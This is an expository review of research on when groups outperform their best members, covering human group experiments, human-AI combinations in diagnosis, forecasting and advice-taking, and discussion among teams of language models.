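The psychologist Ivan Steiner compared what a group achieves with what it could achieve. A group's potential productivity is the most it could do given its members' resources and the demands of the task. What it actually accomplishes also depends on motivation and coordination, as Steiner (1966), in *Models for inferring relationships between group size and potential group productivity*, observed. *The case of process loss in a variety of tasks* gives his account as an equation:

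actual productivity = potential productivity − process loss.

A group's potential depends on the kind of task. In a rope pull, the potential is the sum of the members' individual pulls. For a puzzle that any member might solve, it is the chance that at least one would solve it alone, which is the oracle bound. If three people each have an independent 30% chance of solving the puzzle, the group's potential is about 66%. A group that solved it half the time would do much better than any of its members but would still lose 16 percentage points to poor coordination or low effort.

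Steiner doubted that groups ever reach their potential, and his equation does not allow them to exceed it. A social psychology course from Lumen Learning adds a term to the equation for process gain, meaning anything a group achieves because its members stimulate or build on one another's work.

### Letters and numbers

Some of the best evidence that groups can outperform their most capable members comes from Patrick Laughlin and his colleagues at the University of Illinois. *Effort and Performance* cites a 2002 paper by Laughlin, Bonner and Miner for this finding. Laughlin, Hatch and colleagues then tested how large a group has to be to outperform its best member in *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006).

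In these problems, ten letters stand for the ten digits, and the solver has to work out the code. On each trial, the solver proposes an equation in letters, such as A + B, and receives the answer in letters. The solver then proposes a hypothesis about the code and learns whether it is right. Some equations reveal much more than others. The ten digits add up to 45, so a solver who asks for the sum of all ten letters and receives GC knows that G is 4 and C is 5.

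Fischetti reports in *Better Than Individuals* that the experiment involved 760 students, who worked alone or in groups of two to five. Laughlin and colleagues compared each size of group with the best of an equal number of individuals, so a group of three had to beat the best of three people who had worked separately. Groups of three, four and five all did so, needing fewer trials and proposing more complex equations. Groups of four and five did no better than groups of three, and pairs did only about as well as two people working separately.

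This is close to an equal-budget comparison, because both sides use the same number of people. But performance was measured in trials, not hours of work. If groups spent longer on each equation, a single solver with as much time to think might also have asked better questions.

Working in a different laboratory, Wiley and Jensen (2006) also found that groups of three outperformed the best individuals on similar puzzles (*When Three Heads Are Better Than Two*).

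Groups did less well when they had to infer a general rule from examples. In *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991), groups of four matched only the second-best of four individuals at proposing correct hypotheses, although they matched the best at avoiding implausible ones. Several rules can fit the same examples, so a member who has thought of the right one may be unable to prove it to the others. Deductions in a letters-to-numbers problem are easier to prove because anyone can check them with simple arithmetic.

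### Answers that people can verify

Laughlin attributed the 2006 result to people's ability to adopt correct answers, reject errors and process information together, according to ScienceBlog's *Groups perform better than the best individuals at solving complex problems*. Psychologists summarize part of this explanation as "truth wins", meaning that if one member finds the answer and can show that it is right, the others will accept it. For this to happen, the problem must contain enough information to solve it, and members must know enough to recognize a correct solution when someone explains it.

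If a group always adopts the correct answer when any member proposes it, the group reaches the oracle bound. To exceed that bound, its members have to combine partial solutions. For example, in a puzzle where letters stand for digits, one person might notice that adding H never changes a sum, so H must be 0, and another might use that fact to work out a different letter.

*The Task Space* (2026) reports the broadest test of when groups have an advantage, an experiment with 1,231 people and 20 tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. Participants worked alone, in groups of three or in groups of six. The researchers then compared each real group with an equal number of people drawn at random from those who had worked alone.

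Groups beat a randomly chosen individual on 19 of the 20 tasks but beat the best individual on only five. Across all combinations of task, difficulty and group size, groups beat the average in 93% and the best in 26%. Group performance ranged from three times worse than the best individual to 60% better.

The best predictor of a group's advantage was whether the task had a demonstrably correct answer. Groups did especially well at unscrambling words, where everyone can see that a solution is right, and poorly at moral reasoning. They also beat the best individual at constructing words from given letters but not at writing advertisements, though both tasks require creativity. It is easy to check whether a word exists, but people may argue at length about whether an advertisement is appealing.

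A group that beats the best individual is not always worthwhile. When asked to think of ways to categorize food, groups produced about 1.6 times as many ideas as the best individual. But a group of three uses three people's time, and those people might have produced more ideas by working separately and pooling their lists. Earlier brainstorming experiments used this stricter comparison and found that people who talk to each other produce fewer ideas than the same number working apart.

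A group's advantage can grow or shrink as a task gets harder. When the task was assigning students to rooms, small groups' advantage over the average individual grew as the problem became more complex, but in a game of Whac-a-Mole, their advantage shrank as the difficulty rose.

### Two people judging a faint signal

When people see something for a fraction of a second, they can tell each other how sure they are of what they saw, even though they can't demonstrate it. In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) tested whether sharing their confidence is enough for two people to outperform the better of them working alone.

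Each pair watched two displays of six striped patches, with each display shown for 85 milliseconds. In one display, one patch had slightly higher contrast than the others. Each person privately chose the display they thought contained that patch. If they disagreed, they talked until they reached a joint decision. Bahrami and colleagues measured sensitivity by how sharply a person's choices changed as the difference in contrast grew, so a more sensitive person could reliably detect smaller differences.

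Their model assumes that people communicate only their confidence, which is the strength of the signal they perceived divided by the usual noise in their perception. Count confidence in the second display as positive and confidence in the first as negative. The pair adds the two numbers and chooses the display that the total favors. The signals add up in full. The noise in each person's confidence has a standard deviation of 1, so if it is independent, the noise in the total has a standard deviation of only √2. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two people's sensitivities, the pair's sensitivity is therefore

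(*s*₁ + *s*₂) / √2.

This exceeds the better member's sensitivity only if the weaker member's sensitivity is more than √2 − 1 (about 41%) of the better member's. If the pair could combine the signals with the best possible weights, its sensitivity would be √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²), which is never lower than the better member's.

| Weaker member's sensitivity (stronger = 1) | Pair that adds confidence | Pair with the best weights |
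|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0.7 | 1.20 | 1.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.99 | 1.08 |
| 0.2 | 0.85 | 1.02 |

The difference arises because a pair that simply adds confidence gives the weaker member too much influence.

In the first experiment, the 15 pairs did significantly better than their better members, and the weaker member always had more than half the stronger one's sensitivity. In the second, with 11 pairs, the researchers secretly added visual noise to some of the displays. Pairs still did better than their better member when both members had the same amount of noise, but they did not reliably gain when only one member's display was noisy. In that case, most pairs did worse than their better member if the weaker one had less than 40% of the stronger one's sensitivity.

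The model also predicts that the pair's sensitivity divided by the better member's rises linearly as the two members' sensitivities become more equal, with an intercept and slope of about 0.71 each. The measured intercept was 0.74 and the slope was 0.6.

Two more experiments separated the effects of conversation and feedback. Pairs who learned the right answer after each trial but could share only their choices did no better than their better member. Pairs who could talk but never learned the right answer still did better than their better member.

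The conversation seems to help because it conveys how confident each person is. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, had 38 people do the same task alone and rate how sure they were. Koriat then paired their results and took the more confident answer on each trial. These answers were right 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the better member of each pair. Adding a third person raised the figure to 71.9%.

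The same rule, choosing the more confident person's answer, failed on questions that mislead most people. Koriat asked which of two lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger, and included pictures that most people got wrong. On those pictures, the better member of each pair was right 26.6% of the time, but the more confident answer was right only 19.9% of the time. People were more confident in answers that more people gave, whether or not those answers were correct. So when two people disagree about whether the capital of Australia is Sydney or Canberra, the more confident one is more likely to be wrong.

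Koriat also asked the same people twice, a week apart. On pictures that most people judged correctly, a person's more confident answers were 2.7 percentage points more accurate than their less confident ones. When the two answers came from different people, the difference was 6.6 points. One person's two answers correlated at 0.63, compared with 0.02 for two people's answers, so asking the same person again provided less new information than asking someone else.

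Researchers often blame process loss on people making less effort in a group, competing with one another or suppressing their doubts to preserve agreement. Bahrami and colleagues' results suggest that a group can also fail when everyone is honest and tries hard, because its members cannot tell how reliable each other's confidence is. Gains in perception may be less common than their experiments suggest. The groups in *The Task Space* had no advantage over individuals on another visual task, with randomly moving dots.

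### Hidden profiles

A group should be most useful when its members know different things. Psychologists test this with hidden-profile tasks, in which the facts everyone shares favor the wrong answer, and the right answer becomes clear only if members pool the facts that not everyone has. Researchers have since given such tasks to teams of AI models.

*Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* describes an example in which three judges choose between two candidates. All three know Candidate A's three weaknesses and Candidate B's three strengths. A also has six strengths and B has six weaknesses, but each judge knows only two of A's strengths and two of B's weaknesses, and no two judges know the same ones.

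| | What each judge knows | What the judges know together |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 2 strengths, 3 weaknesses | 6 strengths, 3 weaknesses |
| Candidate B | 3 strengths, 2 weaknesses | 3 strengths, 6 weaknesses |

Each judge would choose B, so B would win a vote, even one weighted by confidence. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* makes the same point with three people who judge a suspect and each hold a different piece of exonerating evidence. The oracle bound on such a question is zero because nobody can answer it correctly alone, but a group that pools its facts can exceed that bound.

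Human groups rarely outperform their best member. A meta-analysis of 65 studies by Lu and colleagues, cited in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the information was split among members (a hidden profile) than when every member had all of it. In these studies, larger groups talked for longer but spent more of the discussion on facts everyone already knew.

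Part of the reason is probability. Suppose each of three judges mentions half of the facts they know, chosen at random. A fact that all three know then has an 87.5% chance of coming up, compared with 50% for a fact that only one knows. People also tend to repeat shared facts once somebody has mentioned them. And because all the judges start by preferring B, they may agree so quickly that they see no reason to keep looking.

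### A general factor in group performance

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the factor behind this pattern general intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues looked for a similar factor in groups. In two studies, 699 people worked in groups of two to five on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation.

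Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. A single factor accounted for 43% of the variation in scores in the first study and 44% in the second, while the next factor accounted for 18% and 20%. In the first study, a group's score on this factor had a correlation of 0.52 with how well it later played checkers against a computer. The correlation was only 0.18 for the average intelligence of the group's members and 0.13 for the intelligence of its most intelligent member, and neither was statistically significant. Groups scored higher on the factor if their members were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes and took more equal turns in conversation.

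Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalyzed six samples and concluded that the evidence for a general factor of collective intelligence was weak. The factor explained little of the variation in scores on many of the tasks. They also argued that some of the correlation between tasks might be a statistical artifact. For example, if some groups made little effort throughout, they would score low on every task, and the tasks would appear to measure a common ability. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, replied that the data did not support this explanation.

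Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, combined 22 studies of 1,356 groups and found strong support for a collective intelligence factor. How well the members worked together predicted a group's score better than their individual skill did. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, found that data from the same 22 studies also fit a model with separate components for memory, attention and reasoning.

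The factor's practical value is less certain. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, found an average correlation of 0.26 between the factor and performance on separate tasks, which corresponds to about 7% of the variation in performance. Most of the studies they examined had not controlled for members' individual intelligence, so part of this modest correlation might reflect some groups having more intelligent members.

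A general factor also does not imply strong synergy, because it is based on differences between groups, not on how each group compares with its own members. Even if every group did 10% worse than its best member on every task, some groups could still do consistently better than others, and the analysis could find a strong factor.

### From small groups to organizations

Most of these groups had between two and six members and worked together for a few hours at most. *The Task Space* notes that laboratory tasks are short, self-contained and require little training. Organizations have long projects, changing circumstances and specialized jobs. Their members also have time to learn whose judgment to trust, which might prevent some of the losses that Bahrami and colleagues found when partners were unequal.

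In a 1989 study of more realistic groups, Michaelsen, Watson and Black argued that experienced groups working for real rewards could outperform any of their members. Others questioned in a published exchange whether those results were more than typical group performance (Tindale, Larson and colleagues, 1992, *Assembly Bonus Effect or Typical Group Performance?*). Experience and rewards do not guarantee a gain. *Effort and Performance* cites studies in which mutual funds run by teams did no better than funds run by one manager, and sometimes did worse.

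The effect of group size may also depend on whether people need to communicate. The statistician Francis Galton collected about 800 guesses of an ox's weight at a livestock fair in the early twentieth century, and their average was more accurate than the winning guess. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2012) contrasts this with an earlier experiment in which groups made joint perceptual judgments. Those groups' performance improved more slowly with size than a model of ideal sharing predicted. Six people can form 15 pairs, but 1,000 people can form 499,500, so a large organization cannot rely on everyone talking to everyone else.

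Organizations deal with this by dividing the work, which small-group experiments test only in a limited way. *The Task Space* found that groups had a greater advantage on tasks they could split into parts, but every task was small enough for one person to attempt. Nobody could run an airline alone, so we learn little about how well an airline is organized by comparing it with its best employee. Improving one team also doesn't necessarily improve the whole organization. In an example from a National Academies Press report, a car factory's body shop becomes more productive, but the factory may not produce any more cars unless the other stages of the assembly line speed up too.

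## Experiments on people working with AI

When one member of a group is an AI program, an experimenter can test the people alone, the AI alone and the two together. If the combination does better than the people alone, the AI has helped them. The combination shows strong synergy only if it also does better than the AI alone. Many experiments never test the AI by itself.

### Experiments from 2020 to 2023

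*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the combinations did better than people alone but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone.

The meta-analysis reports these differences as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, adjusted slightly for small samples. The combinations had a g of 0.64 compared with people alone and −0.23 compared with either people or AI alone, whichever did better. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, the combinations would score 6.4 points more than people alone and 2.3 points less than the better of the two. The human score is the participants' average, so even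 a positive result in the second comparison would not mean the combination beat the best person in the study.

The results depended heavily on which member was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), and when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One research team found both patterns with the same experimental design:

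| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Thomas Malone suggests in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that people who are better than the AI at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust it. Part of the pattern would appear even if people ignored the AI, because the system would then do as well as its better member when that was the person, and worse when it was the AI. But ignoring the AI can't explain why people improved from 81% to 90% on the bird task.

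On average, combinations did worse than their better member when people chose among fixed options (g = −0.27) and better when people created something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but the 34 results for creative tasks were too few to rule out an average of zero for those tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often includes routine parts that a person can leave to the AI, whereas in most of the decision experiments the person and the AI both made the whole decision. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the job in advance. Their results were positive on average, but too few to be conclusive.

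### Newer experiments with generative AI

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, such as image classifiers, which cannot discuss a problem. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) examined whether generative AI had changed the result. Their system uses AI agents to find new papers and extract the numbers, and it repeats the analysis as more papers appear. By October 2026 it had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier meta-analysis.

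People with generative AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the results, from 54 experiments, included a test of the AI alone. In those, the combination did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35), and the average was still negative after the researchers removed outliers (g = −0.20). People checked only 30 papers at each stage of the AI agents' work, but extraction errors are unlikely to explain the pattern because it agrees with the 2024 result.

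Combinations of people and AI did better in experiments where they divided the work. This is a promising lead but weak evidence, because the researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and the 2024 meta-analysis had found no significant effect of dividing the work. The researchers also included only peer-reviewed papers, which often appear long after the experiments, so their results may not show how well people work with the newest models.

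### Ignoring good advice and following bad advice

People who get advice from an AI can reject advice that is right (underreliance) or follow advice that is wrong (overreliance). Berger, Analytis and colleagues measured both mistakes in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), using ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 yes-or-no judgments. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, detecting deepfake videos and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. The AI was right in 77% of cases.

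In 21% of cases, the AI was right and the person's first answer was wrong. People switched to the AI's answer in only 34% of these cases. In another 13% of cases, the AI was wrong and the person's first answer was right, and people kept their own answer 80% of the time. People therefore made more errors by relying on the AI too little than by relying on it too much.

Berger and colleagues compared this with a procedure that keeps the judgments independent. A person and the AI answer separately, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right and rejected its answer in 47% of the cases where it was wrong. These averages give a rough estimate of what each way of settling disagreements achieves in 100 cases:

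| Who settles the 34 disagreements | Right when the AI is right (21 cases) | Right when the AI is wrong (13 cases) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person, ignoring the AI | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| First person, after seeing the AI's advice | 7.1 | 10.4 | 17.5 |
| Second person, working independently | 14.9 | 6.1 | 21 |
| The AI | 21 | 0 | 21 |
| Someone who always picks the right answer | 21 | 13 | 34 |

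The AI's advice helped people, but they would have done better by always following it. Their own knowledge was still valuable, because they started with the right answer in 13 of the cases that the AI got wrong. They had difficulty recognizing those cases.

The tiebreaker was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points on average. By the rough estimate in the table, it only matched the AI alone overall. It beat the AI in the datasets where people with advice already did, and narrowed the AI's lead in the others. The procedure also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, and that person must be reasonably good at the task. In the hotel-review dataset, unaided people were right only 51% of the time, so their tiebreaking votes were little better than chance.

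The researchers also separated two reasons people used advice badly. People had trouble telling right advice from wrong, and they were generally reluctant to accept advice. These problems have different remedies, because someone who can tell when the AI is wrong should overrule it in those cases, but someone who can't should usually follow whichever is more accurate, their own judgment or the AI's. Explanations did not reliably solve either problem. When the AI explained its answers, the tiebreaker procedure was still clearly more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons.

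### Learning when to trust an AI

People can hardly learn to recognize when an AI is wrong if nobody tells them the right answers. In their paper on human learning, Berger and colleagues reexamined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that participants had few chances to learn. A typical study had one session of about 30 cases and no practice. Only ten of the papers included conditions in which participants were given the right answer after each case.

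Combinations tended to do better when participants received this feedback, especially if the AI also explained its answers. With both feedback and explanations, the average g was 0.3, compared with −0.31 for explanations without feedback. An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, but someone who is later told the right answer may learn which kinds of explanation to distrust. For example, a doctor might notice that the AI tends to be wrong when it bases a diagnosis on the color of a skin lesion.

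The evidence for this is only suggestive. The figure of 0.3 comes from 24 results, and its range of uncertainty includes zero. None of the studies assigned some participants to receive feedback and others not to, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. Still, the reanalysis weakens one interpretation of the 2024 result, that people are bound to use AI badly. Most of the experiments tested people who were new to the system, whereas a radiologist might use the same program for years. But many professionals receive late or unreliable feedback, so even after years of use they would not always learn when to trust the program.

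### Pooling diagnoses

Researchers can avoid the problem of people handling AI advice badly by using a formula to combine human and AI answers. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) combined physicians' diagnoses of 2,133 written medical cases with those of five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The physicians provided 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses, and each model listed up to five diagnoses per case in order of probability. The physicians and models never communicated.

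The researchers matched different names for the same disease and scored each diagnosis by its place on a list. First place earned one point, second earned half a point, third earned a third of a point, and so on. They multiplied the points by weights that reflected how accurate the physicians as a group, and each model individually, had been on a separate set of cases.

This method can find an answer that no member ranked first. Suppose a physician and two models each rank a different wrong diagnosis first, and all three rank pulmonary embolism second. If their weights are equal, each wrong diagnosis scores 1 and the embolism scores 1.5, so the embolism tops the joint list. A group using this method can therefore exceed the oracle bound for its members' first choices.

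Combining one physician with one model gave better results than either alone, even though four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician. Mixed groups also beat groups of only physicians or only models. Both combinations did better because physicians and models made different mistakes. When a model left the right diagnosis off its list, which happened in 34% to 54% of cases depending on the model, an individual physician included it 30% to 38% of the time. When both members of a pair were wrong, two models were more likely to give the same wrong diagnosis than a physician and a model were.

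This is good evidence for strong synergy because the study used many cases and tested the weights on cases that had not been used to set them. But it covers only models from about 2024 and cases that the platform's editors chose partly for their educational value. Zöller and colleagues expect smaller gains in ordinary practice.

### Searching for a hidden word

Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, found strong synergy in a different kind of task, where each member builds on earlier members' work. Players tried to guess a hidden word, such as "satellite", and after each guess received a score for how similar its meaning was to the hidden word's. A game had ten rounds of ten guesses, and each round began with the best guess from the previous round. In mixed games, either a person or Gemini 2.5 Flash played each round, and the people did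 not know that some guesses came from an AI.

| Group | Average best score per round |
|---|---|
| People and Gemini | 87.8 |
| Gemini and GPT-5.1 | 72.8 |
| Gemini only | 65.3 |
| GPT-5.1 only | 64.1 |

Mixed groups also did significantly better than human-only groups, in which each person played one round. Their advantage was mainly speed, since the human groups caught up in the last two rounds. Every group had 100 guesses, so the mixed groups' advantage did not come from guessing more often.

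The AI usually guessed words close to the best one so far, even when that word had a low score. For example, if the hidden word was "compass" and the best guess so far was a musical instrument, the AI might keep naming instruments. People were more willing to give up on a low-scoring word and try something unrelated. Their guesses gave the AI better starting points, and it did much better than in games without people, while the people's own scores hardly changed.

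Pairing two AI models brought part of the benefit, so some of the gain came from mixing different kinds of player and did not require a person. Li and colleagues tried other prompts and more random output, but neither helped the AI-only groups. A model that recognized dead ends better might need people less. Guessing single words with an exact score after every attempt is much simpler than writing a novel or designing an experiment.

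### Skill at working with AI

If the interaction itself produces gains, some people may be better at working with AI than others. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analyzed data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. Working alone, people answered 55.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 71% for GPT-4o and 39% for the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B.

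Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by about 24 percentage points, and working with Llama raised it by about 16. Each combination did better than its better member alone. People improved even with Llama, which did worse than they did alone, and even on questions the AI could not solve alone. This suggests that they did more than copy the AI's answers. A person might notice a mistake in the model's algebra and still use its approach to the problem.

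Riedl and Weidmann estimated each person's ability to work alone and their ability to work with AI. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.34, so people who did better alone tended to do better with AI, though with many exceptions. In a subsample with more questions per person, which allowed better estimates, the correlation was 0.64. The two abilities therefore seem to be distinct, but they may be more closely related than the lower correlation suggests.

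People did better with AI if their messages showed theory of mind, meaning that they were thinking about what the model knew or had misunderstood. The ability to read others' emotions similarly predicted how well human groups performed. In these data, theory of mind also predicted the quality of the AI's replies from one question to the next, but not how well people did alone. However, the researchers measured it from the messages, and a clear message may get a better reply whether or not its writer thought about the model's knowledge.

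The most direct evidence of interaction comes from questions that both the person and the model were likely to get wrong. On these, people who were especially good at working with AI scored about 7 percentage points above the oracle bound, the estimated chance that at least one of the two would be right alone. The 7-point estimate is uncertain, and the true difference could be close to zero. Conversations also give a model extra attempts and more computation, so some of the gain over the model alone might disappear if the model had the same budget without the person.

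The same analysis gave very different results for an older dataset in which people received an AI's advice and explanations but could not reply. They did better than unaided people when the AI was right, but worse on every question it got wrong. They achieved only 21% to 38% of the gain possible from always choosing the better answer. Conversation may therefore allow gains that one-way advice does not, although the two datasets also differed in their tasks and AI systems.

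*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) also attributes its results to the abilities people brought with them. The study was small, with 26 teams of three people, 14 of which could use one of four language models. It sorted people into those who adopted the model's answer, those who used the model to check their own answer, and those who went back and forth with it. Since people chose their own style, the comparison cannot separate the effect of a style from the abilities of those who used it.

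### Medical trials that include AI alone

Medical trials often show that AI helps physicians. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, for example, physicians listed the right diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with AI and 65% without it. A trial can show whether physicians also help the AI only if it includes a test of the AI alone.

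A 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues tested physicians' diagnostic reasoning with and without GPT-4. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the median score was 74% for physicians with their usual resources, 76% for those who could also use GPT-4, and 92% for GPT-4 alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a later trial on how to treat patients, in which GPT-4 did raise physicians' scores, but they did not outperform GPT-4 alone.

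The first of these results led to a 2026 trial with 70 physicians. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, used the same cases and scoring but instructed GPT-4 to work as a partner. The physician and the AI each assessed the case, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed and critiqued each diagnosis. Some physicians gave their opinion first, and others saw the AI's first.

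| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with usual resources | 75% |
| Physicians first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physicians | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The AI alone scored about as well as in the earlier trial, so a better model does not explain why physicians gained more from it this time. The new procedure probably helped, although physicians in the second trial may also have had more experience with such tools. The combinations of physician and AI still scored slightly below the AI alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

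One reason may be that the assessments were less independent than the design intended, which would leave the AI with less to add to the physician's ideas. In a sample of cases where the physician went first, the AI's list, which was meant to be independent, contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. In 8% of cases where physicians answered first, their score for the final diagnosis and next steps fell after they consulted the AI.

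AI alone had a much larger lead on rare diseases. In *RareLens* (2026), the system alone successfully completed 21.3% of cases from start to finish, while physicians using it completed 10% and physicians without it completed 0.8%. Newer general models also perform well on their own. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarizes a study in *Science* in which OpenAI's o1 consistently outperformed physicians, including on real emergency department cases.

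### Forecasting

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested how well people and models predicted events that had not yet happened. It used 30 technology projects raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and asked which project in each pair would raise more. The human forecasters were 346 managers and three investors with business degrees. All forecasters received the same information, and the projects had started after the models' training data ended.

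The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordered about 79% of the pairs correctly, compared with about 60% for the best human forecaster. No combination of human and AI forecasts beat the best model. With only 30 projects, a small gain would have been hard to detect, but there was clearly no large one.

The AI forecasting system in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) performed about as well as superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. It was less accurate than the consensus in busy prediction markets, where traders bet on what will happen. But its errors differed enough from the market's that its forecasts were still a useful addition to the consensus.

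### Nothing to add, or a wasteful procedure

When a person and an AI together do no better than the AI alone, the person may have had nothing useful to add, or the procedure may have wasted what they had. An experimenter can distinguish these cases by first collecting independent answers from both and checking how often the person is right when the AI is wrong.

In the data that Berger and colleagues used, the AI was wrong in about 23% of cases, and people were right in more than half of those. The usual procedure of giving people the AI's advice lost many of these correct answers, and many of the AI's own. Zöller and colleagues' physicians also knew many diagnoses that the models had missed, and a formula made use of that knowledge.

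The Kickstarter forecasts fit the first explanation better. Csaszar and colleagues combined forecasts that people and models had made separately, so nobody could have worsened the result by ignoring good advice. People probably knew little that the best model had missed about the projects, though a more sophisticated weighting of the forecasts might still have produced a small gain.

A person's lack of useful knowledge can explain why a combination fails to beat the AI, but not why it does worse, because the person could match the AI's score by accepting its answers. In the rare-disease results, physicians alone succeeded in only 0.8% of cases, so choosing perfectly between their answers and the AI's could have raised the AI's 21.3% success rate to at most 22.1%. The combination also lost more than half of the AI's successes, which the physicians' lack of knowledge cannot explain.

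Independent judgments, feedback or a better division of labor may bring out any useful knowledge people have. If they have none, letting the AI work alone is most accurate, although a hospital might still want a physician to take responsibility for the decision.

### What happens as models improve

Several of these results suggest that people contribute less as models get better. In Zöller and colleagues' study, adding physicians helped the worst model most and the best model least. In Riedl and Weidmann's study, GPT-4o was 32 percentage points more accurate than Llama when each worked alone, but only about six points more accurate when each worked with a person. Working with a person therefore raised Llama's accuracy by about 26 points more than GPT-4o's.

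Part of this decline is arithmetic. Suppose a physician knows the right diagnosis in a third of the cases that a model misses. If the model misses 45% of cases, the physician could raise accuracy by up to 15 percentage points. If a better model misses only 6%, the physician could raise it by at most two. Preventing a third of the remaining errors could still save many lives, but the physician would have to find a few mistakes among many right answers. A physician who wrongly overruled the better model in 3% of all cases would introduce more errors than they corrected.

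The decline is not inevitable. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that even a weaker forecaster can be valuable if its errors are independent of the others'. The human contribution will disappear quickly if better models remove mainly the errors that people could have caught, but if they remove all kinds of error equally, people will still be able to correct the same share of those that remain.

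These experiments may also understate what people can add outside the laboratory. In the experiments with written medical cases and Kickstarter projects, people and AI had the same information. A physician with a real patient can notice a tremor that nobody has written down, and a manager may know that an important supplier is about to close. That knowledge could make the person and AI together better than the AI alone, even if the person reasoned less well. But the person's advantage might come from access to information rather than intelligence, and an AI with a camera or the supplier's accounts could remove it.

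The "human obsolescence" definition of superintelligence, under which adding people no longer improves a system's results, is therefore hard to test with a single experiment. The best model in the Kickstarter tournament seems to have met this definition on that one task, at least against the combinations the researchers tried. A model that does better alone than with an adviser who misuses its answers has not met it, because the same person might improve its results under a better procedure.

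## Experiments on teams of AI models

When every member of a team is an AI model, experimenters can test each member alone as often as they like. They can also measure computation, usually in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. This makes comparisons at equal computation much easier than they are with human-machine systems.

### Four models in discussion

Pappu and colleagues tested teams of four different models on five benchmarks. Each model first answered alone. The four then discussed the question for four rounds and gave their final answers separately, and the majority answer counted as the team's. The models had no fixed roles and no leader.

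The paper's headline result is that these teams fell short by 6.3% to 41.1%. That is the gap between the teams and the oracle bound. The gap between the teams and their best single model is much smaller:

| Benchmark | Best single model | Team | Team told which member is strongest | Oracle bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (academic subjects) | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
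| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

Without help, the teams scored lower than their best model on all five benchmarks. On four, the gap was two points or less, and each benchmark had only 100 questions, so these teams did about as well as their best member. The gap was larger on MATH-500, where two of the four models scored below 40% and could outvote better ones. On every benchmark the teams beat their average member by about 9 to 13 points, which is weak synergy.

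Teams that were told which member was strongest on each question beat the best single model on four benchmarks. No real team would have this information, because the researchers identified the strongest member by checking whose answers were right. A team that always adopted that member's answer would have scored 47.5% on Humanity's Last Exam (the oracle bound), but these teams scored 36%.

The discussing teams did score higher than four models that voted without talking, on all five benchmarks and by 14 points on Humanity's Last Exam. Pappu and colleagues also tried a debate, in which models revised their answers after reading the others', and a version of the discussion in which members could abstain. Without the hint, at least one of these two procedures beat the best single model on three benchmarks, but never by more than two points. With several procedures and so few questions, some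 would probably come out slightly ahead by luck.

### Compromise instead of deference

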